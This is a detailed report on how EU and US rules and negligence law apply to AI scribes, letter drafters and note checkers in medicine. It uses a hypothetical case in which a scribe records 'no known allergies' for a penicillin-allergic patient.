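The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places most of its duties on *high-risk* systems. A clinical tool usually qualifies as high-risk under Article 6(1), which covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside body to certify it. A tool that suggests diagnoses, or a note checker that warns doctors against prescribing a particular drug, is at least Class IIa in the EU, so it needs that certificate and is high-risk. A scribe that only drafts notes is probably not a device, and even if it were a Class I device, it would not normally be high-risk.

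The EU has not said whether scribes are medical devices, so their status under the AI Act is also unsettled. If a scribe did count as a device, Rule 11 would probably make it high-risk under the Act. The Commission's proposed revision of device law would weaken this link by moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

Article 6(2) makes a separate list of uses high-risk whether or not the product is a medical device. Most of these uses, such as hiring and policing, are unrelated to clinical notes. But the list also includes emergency patient triage and emotion recognition, so a scribe could be high-risk if it also ranked patients by urgency in an emergency department or inferred their emotions from their voices.

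None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The GDPR half of the Digital Omnibus is still pending in Brussels, but the half that amends the AI Act is in force, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported on 29 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says include medical devices, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A hospital that buys an AI scribe that suggests diagnoses today will wait about twenty months for the Act's main protections. It may wait longer, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly.

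### What the vendor owes and what the hospital owes

Under the Act, the *provider* is a company that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. The term is confusing in health care, where Americans use it for doctors and hospitals. A hospital that uses the system is the *deployer*.

The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security. After the sale, it must keep monitoring how the system performs.

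Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and keep the logs for at least six months. If the hospital sees a serious incident, it must tell the provider and the authorities. These duties don't apply to the scribe in the penicillin case, but they would help after an error like that one, because there would be logs to examine and other hospitals might hear about the problem.

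A hospital can also become a provider without intending to. Article 25 gives it the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital's IT team might add a standing instruction to every doctor's scribe template: "End with the three most likely diagnoses and a recommended treatment." This changes the purpose of the vendor's tool from writing notes to diagnosing patients.

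The hospital would then need documentation about a model it did not build. The original vendor has to cooperate and supply information unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, a restriction vendors have good reason to include in their licences.

The hospital might avoid Article 6(1), which arguably doesn't apply to devices that need no outside certification. EU device law exempts some devices that hospitals make and use themselves from that certification. But the exemption depends partly on there being no equivalent product on the market that would meet the patients' needs, and several vendors probably sell one. Locking the template is much easier than winning this argument. It is less clear how the rules apply when a single doctor types the same request once, which is another reason to train staff.

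### Duties that don't depend on high risk

Article 4 has applied since February 2025. As originally enacted, it requires providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they can, that staff who use AI have enough *AI literacy* to use it properly. For an AI scribe, that would include knowing that the software can invent negative findings as well as omit positive ones. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted to replace this requirement with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such training. A hospital should check the amended Article 4 before treating the training as compulsory, but skipping it would be unwise either way.

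The transparency duties in Article 50 don't fit clinical notes well. If a system interacts directly with people, its vendor must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI. This covers a chatbot that takes a patient's history, but a scribe that only listens doesn't obviously interact with the patient. Vendors must also mark AI-generated text in a form that other software can detect. Cooley lists an extended deadline for this duty. Tools are exempt if they help with standard editing or don't substantially change the meaning of what the user put in. An accurate summary might qualify. A summary that turns a penicillin allergy into "no known allergies" changes the meaning, but it would be odd if a vendor's duty to mark its text depended on whether each note was accurate.

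Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the companies that make the underlying language models to document them, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and give technical information to companies that build on the models. In the penicillin case, the scribe vendor could therefore learn the model's known limits. The hospital has no such right against the developer and would have to ask the vendor.

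A scribe vendor that adapts someone else's model rarely takes on these duties. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

### The American model card

The closest American equivalent to the AI Act's documentation duties will end on 28 December 2026. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some Medicare programmes.

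The HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) set conditions for *predictive decision support interventions*. As Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, the rule defines these as technology that supports decision-making using algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about each such tool, in a list often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its training data, its performance and its known risks. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools.

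A language model derives relationships from training data, but it is debatable, as in device law, whether a scribe or a tool that drafts letters *supports decision-making*. A note checker that evaluates a chart for clinical gaps fits the definition better. But ONC's *Decision support* explains that the duty covers only tools that the developer supplies as part of a certified product, whoever built them. It does not cover a scribe that a hospital buys separately from another vendor.

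In the follow-up rule, HTI-5, ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and dropping the model cards. The final rule removes 14 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The final rule still drops the model cards, along with the risk management duty. It appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026, and GAO gives 28 December as the effective date for most of it.

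According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the paperwork discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital committees that choose and monitor software, not doctors treating patients.

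The critics have the stronger argument, at least for documentation tools. The FDA does not regulate most AI scribes, so relying on it for their safety mostly leaves that responsibility with the buyer. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. It also recommends recording how often staff correct a tool. Its example is a Medicare pilot in Texas, where AI approved 62% of requests for treatment and human review raised the figure to 84%. The difference became public only because the government had kept records and a campaign group sued to get them.

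### Discrimination

The anti-discrimination rule that ONC mentioned is section 92.210 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. HHS wrote it in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. DLA Piper (2024) notes that Medicare payments count as federal money under the rule, so it covers nearly every hospital. The rule does not usually bind the vendor.

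Section 92.210 forbids discrimination through *patient care decision support tools*. The rule's definition, as DLA Piper quotes it, includes any automated or non-automated tool used "to support clinical decision-making", so a paper checklist can count. Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input, and then to reduce the risk that each of those tools discriminates.

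In its explanation of the rule, HHS left out tools for purely administrative work such as billing and medical coding. Section 92.210 therefore doesn't cover a note checker that looks for missing billing codes, but it does cover one that prompts doctors about untreated conditions. It's less clear whether it covers a scribe. If a scribe's speech recognition mishears patients with a particular accent more often, their notes will contain more mistakes, and doctors who rely on those notes will make worse decisions. That looks like the harm the rule is meant to prevent. However, a scribe takes in sound and has no field for national origin, so a hospital that searches its software for protected inputs could overlook it. Comparing the scribe's error rates across groups of patients would reveal the problem, though the rule doesn't clearly require that test.

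Repealing the model card makes it harder for hospitals to find out whether other tools use traits such as race or age, because the card listed that information. ONC has relied on the anti-discrimination rule while removing one of the easier ways to comply with it.

The duty is clearer when tools that draft letters also translate them. Another provision in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), section 92.201, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when accuracy is essential. Discharge instructions translated into Spanish would surely meet that test, and a doctor who doesn't read Spanish cannot review them.

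### California lets review replace the label

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of an audio message. The law does not cover messages about scheduling and billing (Morgan Lewis, *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers*, 2024).

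The California Legislature's *California AB 3030* (2024) also exempts any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. Review by a nurse would be enough, but not review by a receptionist. The exemption covers most letters from documentation tools if clinicians use the tools as intended. The note is written for the chart, and the clinician's review should cover the copy that the patient later reads online. The law does not affect a note checker's messages because they go to the doctor.

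Suppose the scribe in the penicillin case also drafts an after-visit letter, and the doctor sends it as carelessly as they signed the note. Nobody has "read and reviewed" the letter, so it needs the disclaimer. The Medical Board of California (2024) can discipline a doctor for a violation, but it would struggle to prove that the doctor hadn't read the letter. A log showing that the letter went out two seconds after it appeared on the screen would help.

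The exemption gives clinics a good reason to have clinicians check letters, since a checked letter doesn't need a label that might worry patients. But it also means that when a hurried reviewer misses something, the patient never learns that AI wrote the letter. The statute does not specify how careful the review must be. A law firm's commentary on LexBlog warns that review could become a rubber stamp and that the exemption might give patients a false sense of security.

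### Texas asks for disclosure as well

Texas has two laws that overlap awkwardly. SB 1188 lets practitioners use AI "for diagnostic purposes", including to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. Practitioners must tell patients that they use AI and review all records created with it to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. Unlike in California, practitioners who review the output must still disclose their use of AI.

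SB 1188's disclosure duty shouldn't apply to an AI scribe that only writes notes, because the scribe doesn't diagnose. But the duty to review covers "all records created with artificial intelligence", not only diagnostic ones. A doctor who uses one product to suggest diagnoses and another to write notes may therefore have to review the notes as a condition of using the diagnostic one. The law also requires health care organisations to keep electronic health records physically in the United States, which HIPAA does not.

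The second law, HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026 and may cover every documentation tool. According to PlainStamp's *Texas TRAIGA*, its disclosure duty applies when an AI system is "used in relation to health care service or treatment". TAFP's *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*, written for the state's family physicians, says that the patient must get the disclosure by the date of the first service, except in an emergency, and that it must be conspicuous and in plain language.

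The law's wording, which Reed Smith calls "clunky", makes it unclear what the clinic has to disclose. The health care clause takes its content from a duty on government agencies to tell consumers that they are interacting with an AI system. A patient talking to a doctor isn't interacting with an AI scribe in any ordinary sense, and still less with a note checker that runs overnight. On that reading, the law covers little beyond chatbots and phone agents. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* takes the broader view that the law could affect virtually any AI used in connection with care.

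A careful clinic would follow the broad reading, because a paragraph in the registration papers is easy to add. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce HB 149, and must first give the clinic 60 days to fix a violation. But Texas lets doctors record their own conversations without asking permission, so HB 149 may be the only state statute that requires them to tell patients about an ordinary AI scribe.

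The table shows how each rule applies to the three kinds of tool, assuming that the scribe and the letter drafter add no clinical suggestions of their own.

| Rule | AI scribe | Letter drafter | Note checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties, from August 2028 | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if it gives treatment warnings or suggests diagnoses |
| EU duty to mark AI text | Arguable | Arguable | Probably not for short prompts |
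| HTI-1 model card, until 28 December 2026 | Doubtful, and only in certified software | Doubtful, and only in certified software | Likely for clinical checks in certified software |
| Section 92.210 | Arguable | Arguable | Yes for clinical checks, no for billing |
| California AB 3030 | Not for a reviewed note | Yes, unless a clinician reviews the letter | No |
| Texas SB 1188 disclosure | No | No | Yes, if it recommends a diagnosis or treatment |
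| Texas HB 149 disclosure | Yes on the broad reading | Yes on the broad reading | Yes on the broad reading |

### Federal pressure on state laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to discourage states from regulating AI for several years. President Trump then sought to limit state AI laws by executive order. On 11 December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it found too burdensome.

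The order did not suspend AB 3030 or either Texas law, because a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. A clinic that dropped its notices because of the order alone would still be breaking state law. The order singles out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, but it also directs officials to look for state laws that force companies using AI to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A required disclaimer on a doctor's letter is a kind of compelled speech. Courts usually allow rules that make businesses state plain facts, but in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required pregnancy clinics to post notices. A challenge to AB 3030 would not be frivolous, though a short statement about who wrote a letter seems much easier to defend than those notices.

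## What is a clinician answerable for after signing an AI-drafted note?

When the doctor in the penicillin case signed the note, "no known allergies" legally became the doctor's own statement, even though software chose the words. If the false line injures the patient, the doctor may have to defend it in a negligence claim. Even without an injury, a licensing board or an insurer that paid for the visit can ask about it.

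### What a signature does

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, requires the person responsible for a patient's care to review and sign entries in the medical record. *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, states that the signature identifies the physician responsible for a note whether or not AI helped write it.

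The signature also matters as evidence. American courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. But a patient can use a doctor's own statements against the doctor, including someone else's words that the doctor has adopted, and signing a document is about the clearest way to adopt it. A doctor who tells the jury that the software wrote the line therefore won't keep the note out of evidence, and comes close to admitting that they didn't read it.

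According to Henry, the medical associations in *Raphael* argued that a final note reflects the physician's professional judgement. A patient's lawyer could also use this argument to claim that the doctor in the penicillin case judged that the patient had no allergies, even if the doctor never read that line.

A disclaimer is unlikely to help. Some doctors used to end dictated notes with a warning about voice recognition errors. Midwest Medical Edition's *Virtual Scribing* describes legal advice against this, because the warning showed that the doctor knew about the errors and did not fix them. The article supports disclosing only that AI helped write the note. TMLT's *Using AI medical scribes*, guidance from a Texas malpractice insurer, also raises concerns about automatic signatures. A system that lets a doctor sign thirty drafts with one click also logs that the doctor did so.

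The doctor remains responsible for the note after filing it. NHS England tells patients that people who use scribes must make sure the information in the record "remains correct". If the doctor remembers the penicillin allergy that evening, they should add a dated correction and warn anyone already treating the patient. Quietly overwriting the line is risky because record systems usually keep the earlier version and the time of each edit.

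### Negligence in the penicillin case

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove four things, each on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). The table applies them to the doctor who signed the note and the colleague who relied on it.

| Element | The doctor who signed | The colleague who prescribed |
|---|---|---|
| Duty: the clinician owed the patient reasonable care | Yes, from the consultation | Yes, from taking over treatment |
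| Breach: the clinician fell below the standard of care | Probably, if a proper review would have caught the line | Depends on whether a competent prescriber would have asked about allergies |
| Causation: the failure led to the injury | Yes, if an accurate note would have stopped the prescription | Yes, if asking would have revealed the allergy |
| Harm: the patient suffered an injury | The reaction to penicillin | The same reaction |

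Causation is simpler here than in many AI cases. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) points out that a patient must show what would probably have happened with proper care, which may be difficult if nobody can reproduce what the AI would have generated. The penicillin patient doesn't face that problem because the comparison is with an accurate note, however the doctor produced it. A colleague who read "allergic to penicillin" would almost certainly have chosen another drug.

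Other errors are harder to connect to an injury. If a scribe leaves out that a man's back pain wakes him at night, and he sues, he has to show that this detail would have led the next doctor to order a scan and that an earlier scan would have changed the outcome. Any one note is unlikely to lead to a successful claim, according to the Washington journal, but a doctor may sign thousands of notes a year.

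The colleague has a better defence than the signing doctor, because doctors have to rely on one another's records. But penicillin allergy is common and potentially fatal, and asking about it takes a few seconds. If the patient was able to talk, an expert witness might well say that the colleague should have asked, but if the patient arrived unconscious, relying on the record was probably reasonable.

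Even if the colleague was careless, the signing doctor would probably remain liable. Courts generally treat a later doctor's ordinary mistake as a foreseeable result of the first doctor's mistake, and only an extreme mistake relieves the first doctor of liability for the resulting harm. Both doctors could therefore be liable, and the court would divide the damages between them or their employers.

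### How careful does a review have to be?

English courts use the *Bolam* test (1957), under which a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. American courts broadly ask what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and they also rely heavily on expert witnesses.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a Legal Statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. According to 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*, the taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. The statement doesn't bind the courts, but judges are likely to take it seriously. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the statement concludes English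 law can largely deal with such harm without a special liability regime.

Under the statement, reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", and regulators' guidelines help define it. Clyde & Co expects that professionals could be found negligent if they don't properly oversee an AI system's output or don't understand the tool well enough to use it with care.

Skimming a draft before signing it could therefore be negligent, even if many colleagues do the same. NHS England, the defence organisations and vendors' own licence terms all require clinicians to check drafts, so an expert would struggle to present skimming as responsible practice. Pointing to colleagues who skim is a particularly weak defence when the error is in an allergy entry, because checking that line takes so little time.

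Missing an error isn't negligent in itself, though. A doctor who read the whole note and overlooked one plausible phrase has a respectable defence, especially if the phrase concerned something minor. A doctor who signed the draft unread lacks that defence, and the system's log may show whether the doctor read it. A later section covers studies of how many errors careful reviewers catch. If reviewers miss many, defence lawyers will cite those studies, and patients' lawyers will ask why the doctor relied on review alone.

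The standard is less clear for discharge summaries, because nobody has settled how much of the underlying record a reasonable doctor would reread before signing one.

### Could refusing a proven tool be negligent?

The Legal Statement also says that professionals can be negligent by *not* using AI. One of its examples, listed in Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, is a radiologist who fails to use a reasonably priced system that is extremely effective at finding tumours. The standard of care changes as tools become common. An American court reasoned similarly in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Most tugs had no reliable radio, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

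A doctor who types their own notes currently faces little legal risk from this reasoning. The radiologist's software finds disease that a human would miss, whereas an AI scribe mainly saves time. A patient would have to prove that the typed note omitted something important, that a scribe would have recorded it, and that the omission caused an injury.

A note checker is a more plausible candidate. Suppose trials showed that a cheap checker prevented many serious drug errors, and most hospitals installed it. A hospital without one would start to look like the tugboat owner, although a patient would more naturally sue the hospital than a doctor, who doesn't buy the hospital's software. Doctors still wouldn't have to accept every warning, because a checker that improves average performance can still be wrong about a particular patient.

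### Dismissed flags

A note checker can also weaken a doctor's legal position. Suppose it had displayed "The transcript mentions a penicillin allergy, but the note says there are none," and the doctor had clicked "dismiss". The patient's lawyer could then show that the doctor received a specific warning and closed it, perhaps within a second, rather than only that the doctor overlooked a line. In the United States, that might support a claim for punitive damages, which courts award for reckless conduct as well as deliberate wrongdoing.

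The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), which advises American licensing boards, says of AI tools that "once it produces a result, the outcomes cannot be ignored". It says physicians should document why they depart from an AI recommendation and be able to give a reason when they follow one. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (July 2026) asked that boards require records of when clinicians override or reject AI output, so that boards don't simply assume oversight exists.

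Medical Protection, a British-based organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, warns that clinicians who reject an appropriate AI output may face allegations of negligence, while those who follow a bad one may become the "liability sink", the obvious target for a damages claim. Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck* quotes the warning.

The trap is narrower for documentation tools than for software that recommends treatment, because the doctor can usually resolve a mismatch between the transcript and the note by asking the patient. The volume of flags is a bigger problem. If a checker raises fifteen flags per note, doctors will learn to close them unread, and writing a reason for every dismissal would take up the time the scribe saved. A hospital could require reasons only for flags about allergies, doses and other serious risks, and turn off the trivial ones. A short reason such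 as "patient confirmed rash was from a different drug" would then be good evidence in the doctor's favor.

### What the professional bodies say

The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 policy holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Under the policy, physicians must review AI-created records, and if they don't oversee a scribe properly and a patient is harmed, they "will likely be accountable". TMLT summarises the policy as making physicians "fully responsible" for all documentation, which is a little stronger than the original. The federation also reports that state boards based 6% of their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019 on inadequate records, so boards were disciplining physicians for poor records before AI scribes became common.

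The same policy also says that hospitals and insurers that choose AI for clinical decisions should train physicians, give them performance reports and review the tools regularly. But state boards license doctors, and generally can't punish a hospital or software company that ignores this advice. A Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) workgroup, announced in May, is now revisiting the policy, with particular attention to AI that works with little supervision.

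Under the New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025), a doctor's failure to understand or oversee AI properly could amount to "unprofessional or dishonorable conduct". The possible penalties range from a letter of concern to loss of licence.

The American Medical Association adopted its first AI policies in 2018 and 2019 and has since developed principles for generative AI. It argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm, and it lobbies to limit physicians' liability for using AI. For an AI scribe, this principle could point to either the vendor or the doctor. The vendor knows far more about how often the software invents negative findings, but only the doctor heard what the patient said, such as a mention of a penicillin allergy.

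In Britain, the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* makes doctors "responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies like AI". The council expects developers, employers and doctors who create, test or update a tool to remain responsible for that work once the tool is in use. This division is fairer to doctors than making them responsible for everything, but the council has no power over a developer who isn't on its register.

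The council has received few complaints about AI. It received eight in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, according to HSJ (2026), a British health service journal. Of the eight from 2025, the council closed six at the first stage and investigated two, and it has since closed one of those investigations. The figures cover all alleged misuse of AI, so the number about clinical notes may be smaller.

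The medical defence organisations give their members strict advice while campaigning to change the law. Medical Protection's *AI scribe tools could be a gamechanger* (2026) tells doctors to ensure that notes "accurately reflect the consultation and do not omit potentially relevant information". In *AI in the NHS must support doctors* (Nazem, 2026), an adviser at the Medical and Dental Defence Union of Scotland writes that accountability for an AI-assisted discharge summary will rest with "the clinician whose name is attached to the record". In Australia, MDA National treats AI-generated notes as approved by the doctor who conducted the consultation.

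Medical Protection's *“Widening gulf” between AI and the law* (2026), published a month before the organisation's advice on scribes, called for "clear, shared liability" and asked the government to classify AI systems as products, so that patients could more easily sue the makers of defective ones. Pulse reports the organisation's example, in which a GP follows an AI recommendation to increase a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient then has a haemorrhage. Medical Protection thinks the GP remains responsible for the prescription but the developer should also be liable. The next section covers whether the law allows that.

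Doctors should also check what their own indemnity covers. *Common medicolegal dilemmas healthcare professionals are facing with the use of AI* (White, 2025) explains that Medical Protection can help members with claims about their own judgement or actions when using AI, but wouldn't normally cover a failure of the software itself. It also warns doctors to be cautious about contracts that make them indemnify an AI supplier, meaning pay its losses from a claim. A GP who installs a scribe on a colleague's recommendation may have accepted such a term without reading it.

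### When the note supports a bill

In the United States, a note is also evidence for billing. Medicare and private insurers pay for office visits at several levels, and the note has to support the level the doctor bills. Foley & Lardner warns that if unreviewed AI text later supports an inaccurate claim, the organisation may have to repay money and could face scrutiny under the False Claims Act, a federal law that covers claims for government money.

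If a scribe adds a heart and lung examination that never took place, the price of an office visit often stays the same. Since 2021, the billing level has depended on either the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the total time the doctor spent that day. Before then, it depended partly on how much the doctor examined, so an invented examination could directly raise the price. An invented second illness or an invented review of old test results is now more likely to raise it. But the false examination still matters if the doctor bills for the examination itself, and it gives an auditor a reason to doubt the rest of the note.

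A practice that learns of a Medicare overpayment generally has 60 days to report and return it, although a timely investigation can pause that deadline. A person is liable under the False Claims Act only if they knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. One invented examination that a careful reader missed should lead only to repayment. Signing hundreds of drafts unread, especially after colleagues had reported invented findings, looks much more like recklessness.

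The penalties can far exceed the overpayment. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. If a doctor overbilled 1,000 visits by $40 each, the loss would be $40,000 and the tripled damages $120,000, but the penalties could exceed $14 million. Courts can reduce penalties that are unconstitutionally excessive, and most cases settle for much less. Employees who report false claims can receive a share of the recovery, so a billing clerk who notices the same examination in every note has a financial reason to report it.

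This risk is smaller in Leeds, because NHS general practices receive most of their money for the patients on their lists, not for each visit.

### Do scribes raise bills?

Advisory Board (2026) describes three ways an AI scribe can increase a doctor's income: fuller notes can justify a higher visit level, the software may suggest codes the doctor would have left out, and the time saved may let the doctor see more patients. None of these is improper if the note is true.

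*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The study followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, from January 2023 to April 2025, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. UCSF reports that adopters generated 5.8% more relative value units, which Medicare uses to price doctors' work, with no rise in claims denied by insurers.

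The Becker's Physician Leadership article *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* reports an increase of 1.81 relative value units (RVUs) and 0.8 visits a week, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra units came from more care or from fuller documentation and coding. But a routine follow-up visit is worth more than one unit, so the additional visits alone could explain over half of the increase. The steady rate of refused claims is weak evidence that the notes were accurate, because insurers pay many claims without reading the note.

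A larger study of more than 8,500 doctors at five academic centres found a smaller effect. Scribe users saw 1.7% more patients a week, which brought in about $167 a month per doctor, according to mHealth Spot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month*. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports a much larger gain of $1,004 a month per clinician at one health system. That figure comes from an October report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which concluded that scribes and billing tools are raising health care costs.

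Billing levels have clearly risen at hospitals that use AI scribes, but it's harder to show that the scribes caused the rise. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six large health systems between 2018 and 2024. HLTH (2026) reports that the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, and the share for established patients by 7 to 12. But scribes were uncommon for most of that period, and the rules for choosing a level changed in the middle of it. Trilliant thinks the rise probably reflects documentation that follows the billing rules more closely.

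*Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports a Blue Cross Blue Shield study that attributed $942 million in extra costs through 2025 to AI-assisted coding. That figure covers hospital coding in general, not only scribes. Another insurer analysis, described in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, found that many maternity patients with a particular diagnosis code never received a transfusion or other appropriate treatment for that diagnosis. This is more troubling than a rise in visit levels because it suggests that some codes didn't match the care. However, insurers save money when hospitals bill less, and billing companies interviewed for *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* (LaPointe, 2026) blame the billing system, not AI.

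AI scribes probably raise billing somewhat, and nobody has yet established how much of the increase is unjustified. A doctor whose visit levels jump after adopting one is likely to face questions from auditors. The vendor's advertising may weaken the doctor's position. *Policy brief*, a December 2025 article on scribes and coding, notes that the vendor Ambience Healthcare promoted its platform as one that "drives revenue-cycle performance". If the vendor has deleted the audio, the doctor may have only the note as proof of the work.

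### No malpractice ruling yet

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a malpractice case whose outcome depended on an AI-drafted note. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) found no public cases by September, but many claims settle confidentially, and a patient may never learn that software drafted the note.

Courts have dealt with older transcription errors, however. In 2012 an Alabama jury awarded $140 million over the death of a diabetic woman after an error changed 8 units of insulin to 80 in her discharge paperwork. The verdict was against companies involved in the transcription.

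## When does responsibility reach the hospital or the developer?

The patient in the penicillin case would probably collect any compensation from the hospital or its insurer, even if the doctor who signed the note was most at fault. Suing the scribe's vendor is harder. American courts disagree about whether software is a product, and British courts have barely addressed the question. The EU has settled it in patients' favour by counting software as a product, but only for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

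### The hospital answers for its staff

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. If a court finds that the doctor was negligent in signing "no known allergies", the hospital that employs the doctor owes the damages. The same applies if the colleague was negligent in prescribing without asking.

This rule doesn't normally apply to independent contractors, and many doctors in American hospitals are contractors. But patients rarely know who employs their doctor, so courts often hold a hospital liable if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient reasonably relied on that. A court may also treat a contractor as an employee if the hospital controls the work closely enough. Telling contractors which scribe to use, which template to pick and how soon to sign is some evidence of that control.

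A hospital is vicariously liable only if someone working for it was negligent. An AI scribe isn't an employee and can't be negligent, so if the doctor read the draft properly and still missed an error, the patient needs a different legal argument.

### The hospital's own mistakes

A hospital also owes patients duties of its own. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court listed four: to keep buildings and equipment safe, to choose competent doctors, to oversee the people who treat patients, and to adopt and enforce adequate rules. Other states define the duties differently. Medical Economics (2025) reports that hospitals using AI tools are exposed to liability if they fail to validate a product, train staff, arrange consent or audit the results. The table shows what the penicillin patient might allege.

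| Stage | Possible failure | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | The hospital accepted the vendor's accuracy figures without asking what they measured | Purchasing records |
| Testing | It never tried the scribe on consultations that mention allergies | Pilot results |
| Setting up | Its template filled an empty allergy heading with a stock phrase | Software settings |
| Training | It didn't warn doctors that the software invents negative findings | Training materials |
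| Monitoring | It ignored earlier reports of the same false line | Incident reports |

The last allegation would be the most damaging, because a hospital can more easily explain failing to foresee an unusual error than leaving the template unchanged after two doctors had complained. Experts interviewed by Healthcare Dive also recommend retraining staff when the vendor updates the system and continuing audits after the pilot, because accuracy can decline.

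The patient must also prove that better testing would have prevented the injury. Suppose the scribe writes a false allergy line in one note out of every thousand. A pilot that checked 500 notes would have only about a 40% chance of finding at least one such error, so the hospital could argue that a reasonable pilot would have missed the problem. That argument is weaker where the risk is easy to predict. *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of cancer care, where each of more than 400 types of cancer has its own terminology. A cancer centre that tested its scribe only on visits for sore throats would struggle to defend its pilot as reasonable.

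Courts have hesitated to make hospitals investigate everything they buy. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a case about defective jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a product that the treating physician had chosen. The court left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implants, but noted that an investigation would add little if it only duplicated the FDA's. Hospitals can't make that argument about an ordinary AI scribe, because the FDA hasn't examined the software.

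Some patients may prefer to sue the hospital for ordinary negligence, because many states attach extra procedural requirements or damage limits to malpractice claims. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, describe a Georgia case, *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence because the software performed administrative functions. A claim about a badly configured scribe might qualify as ordinary negligence more easily than a claim about a doctor's failure to read the note.

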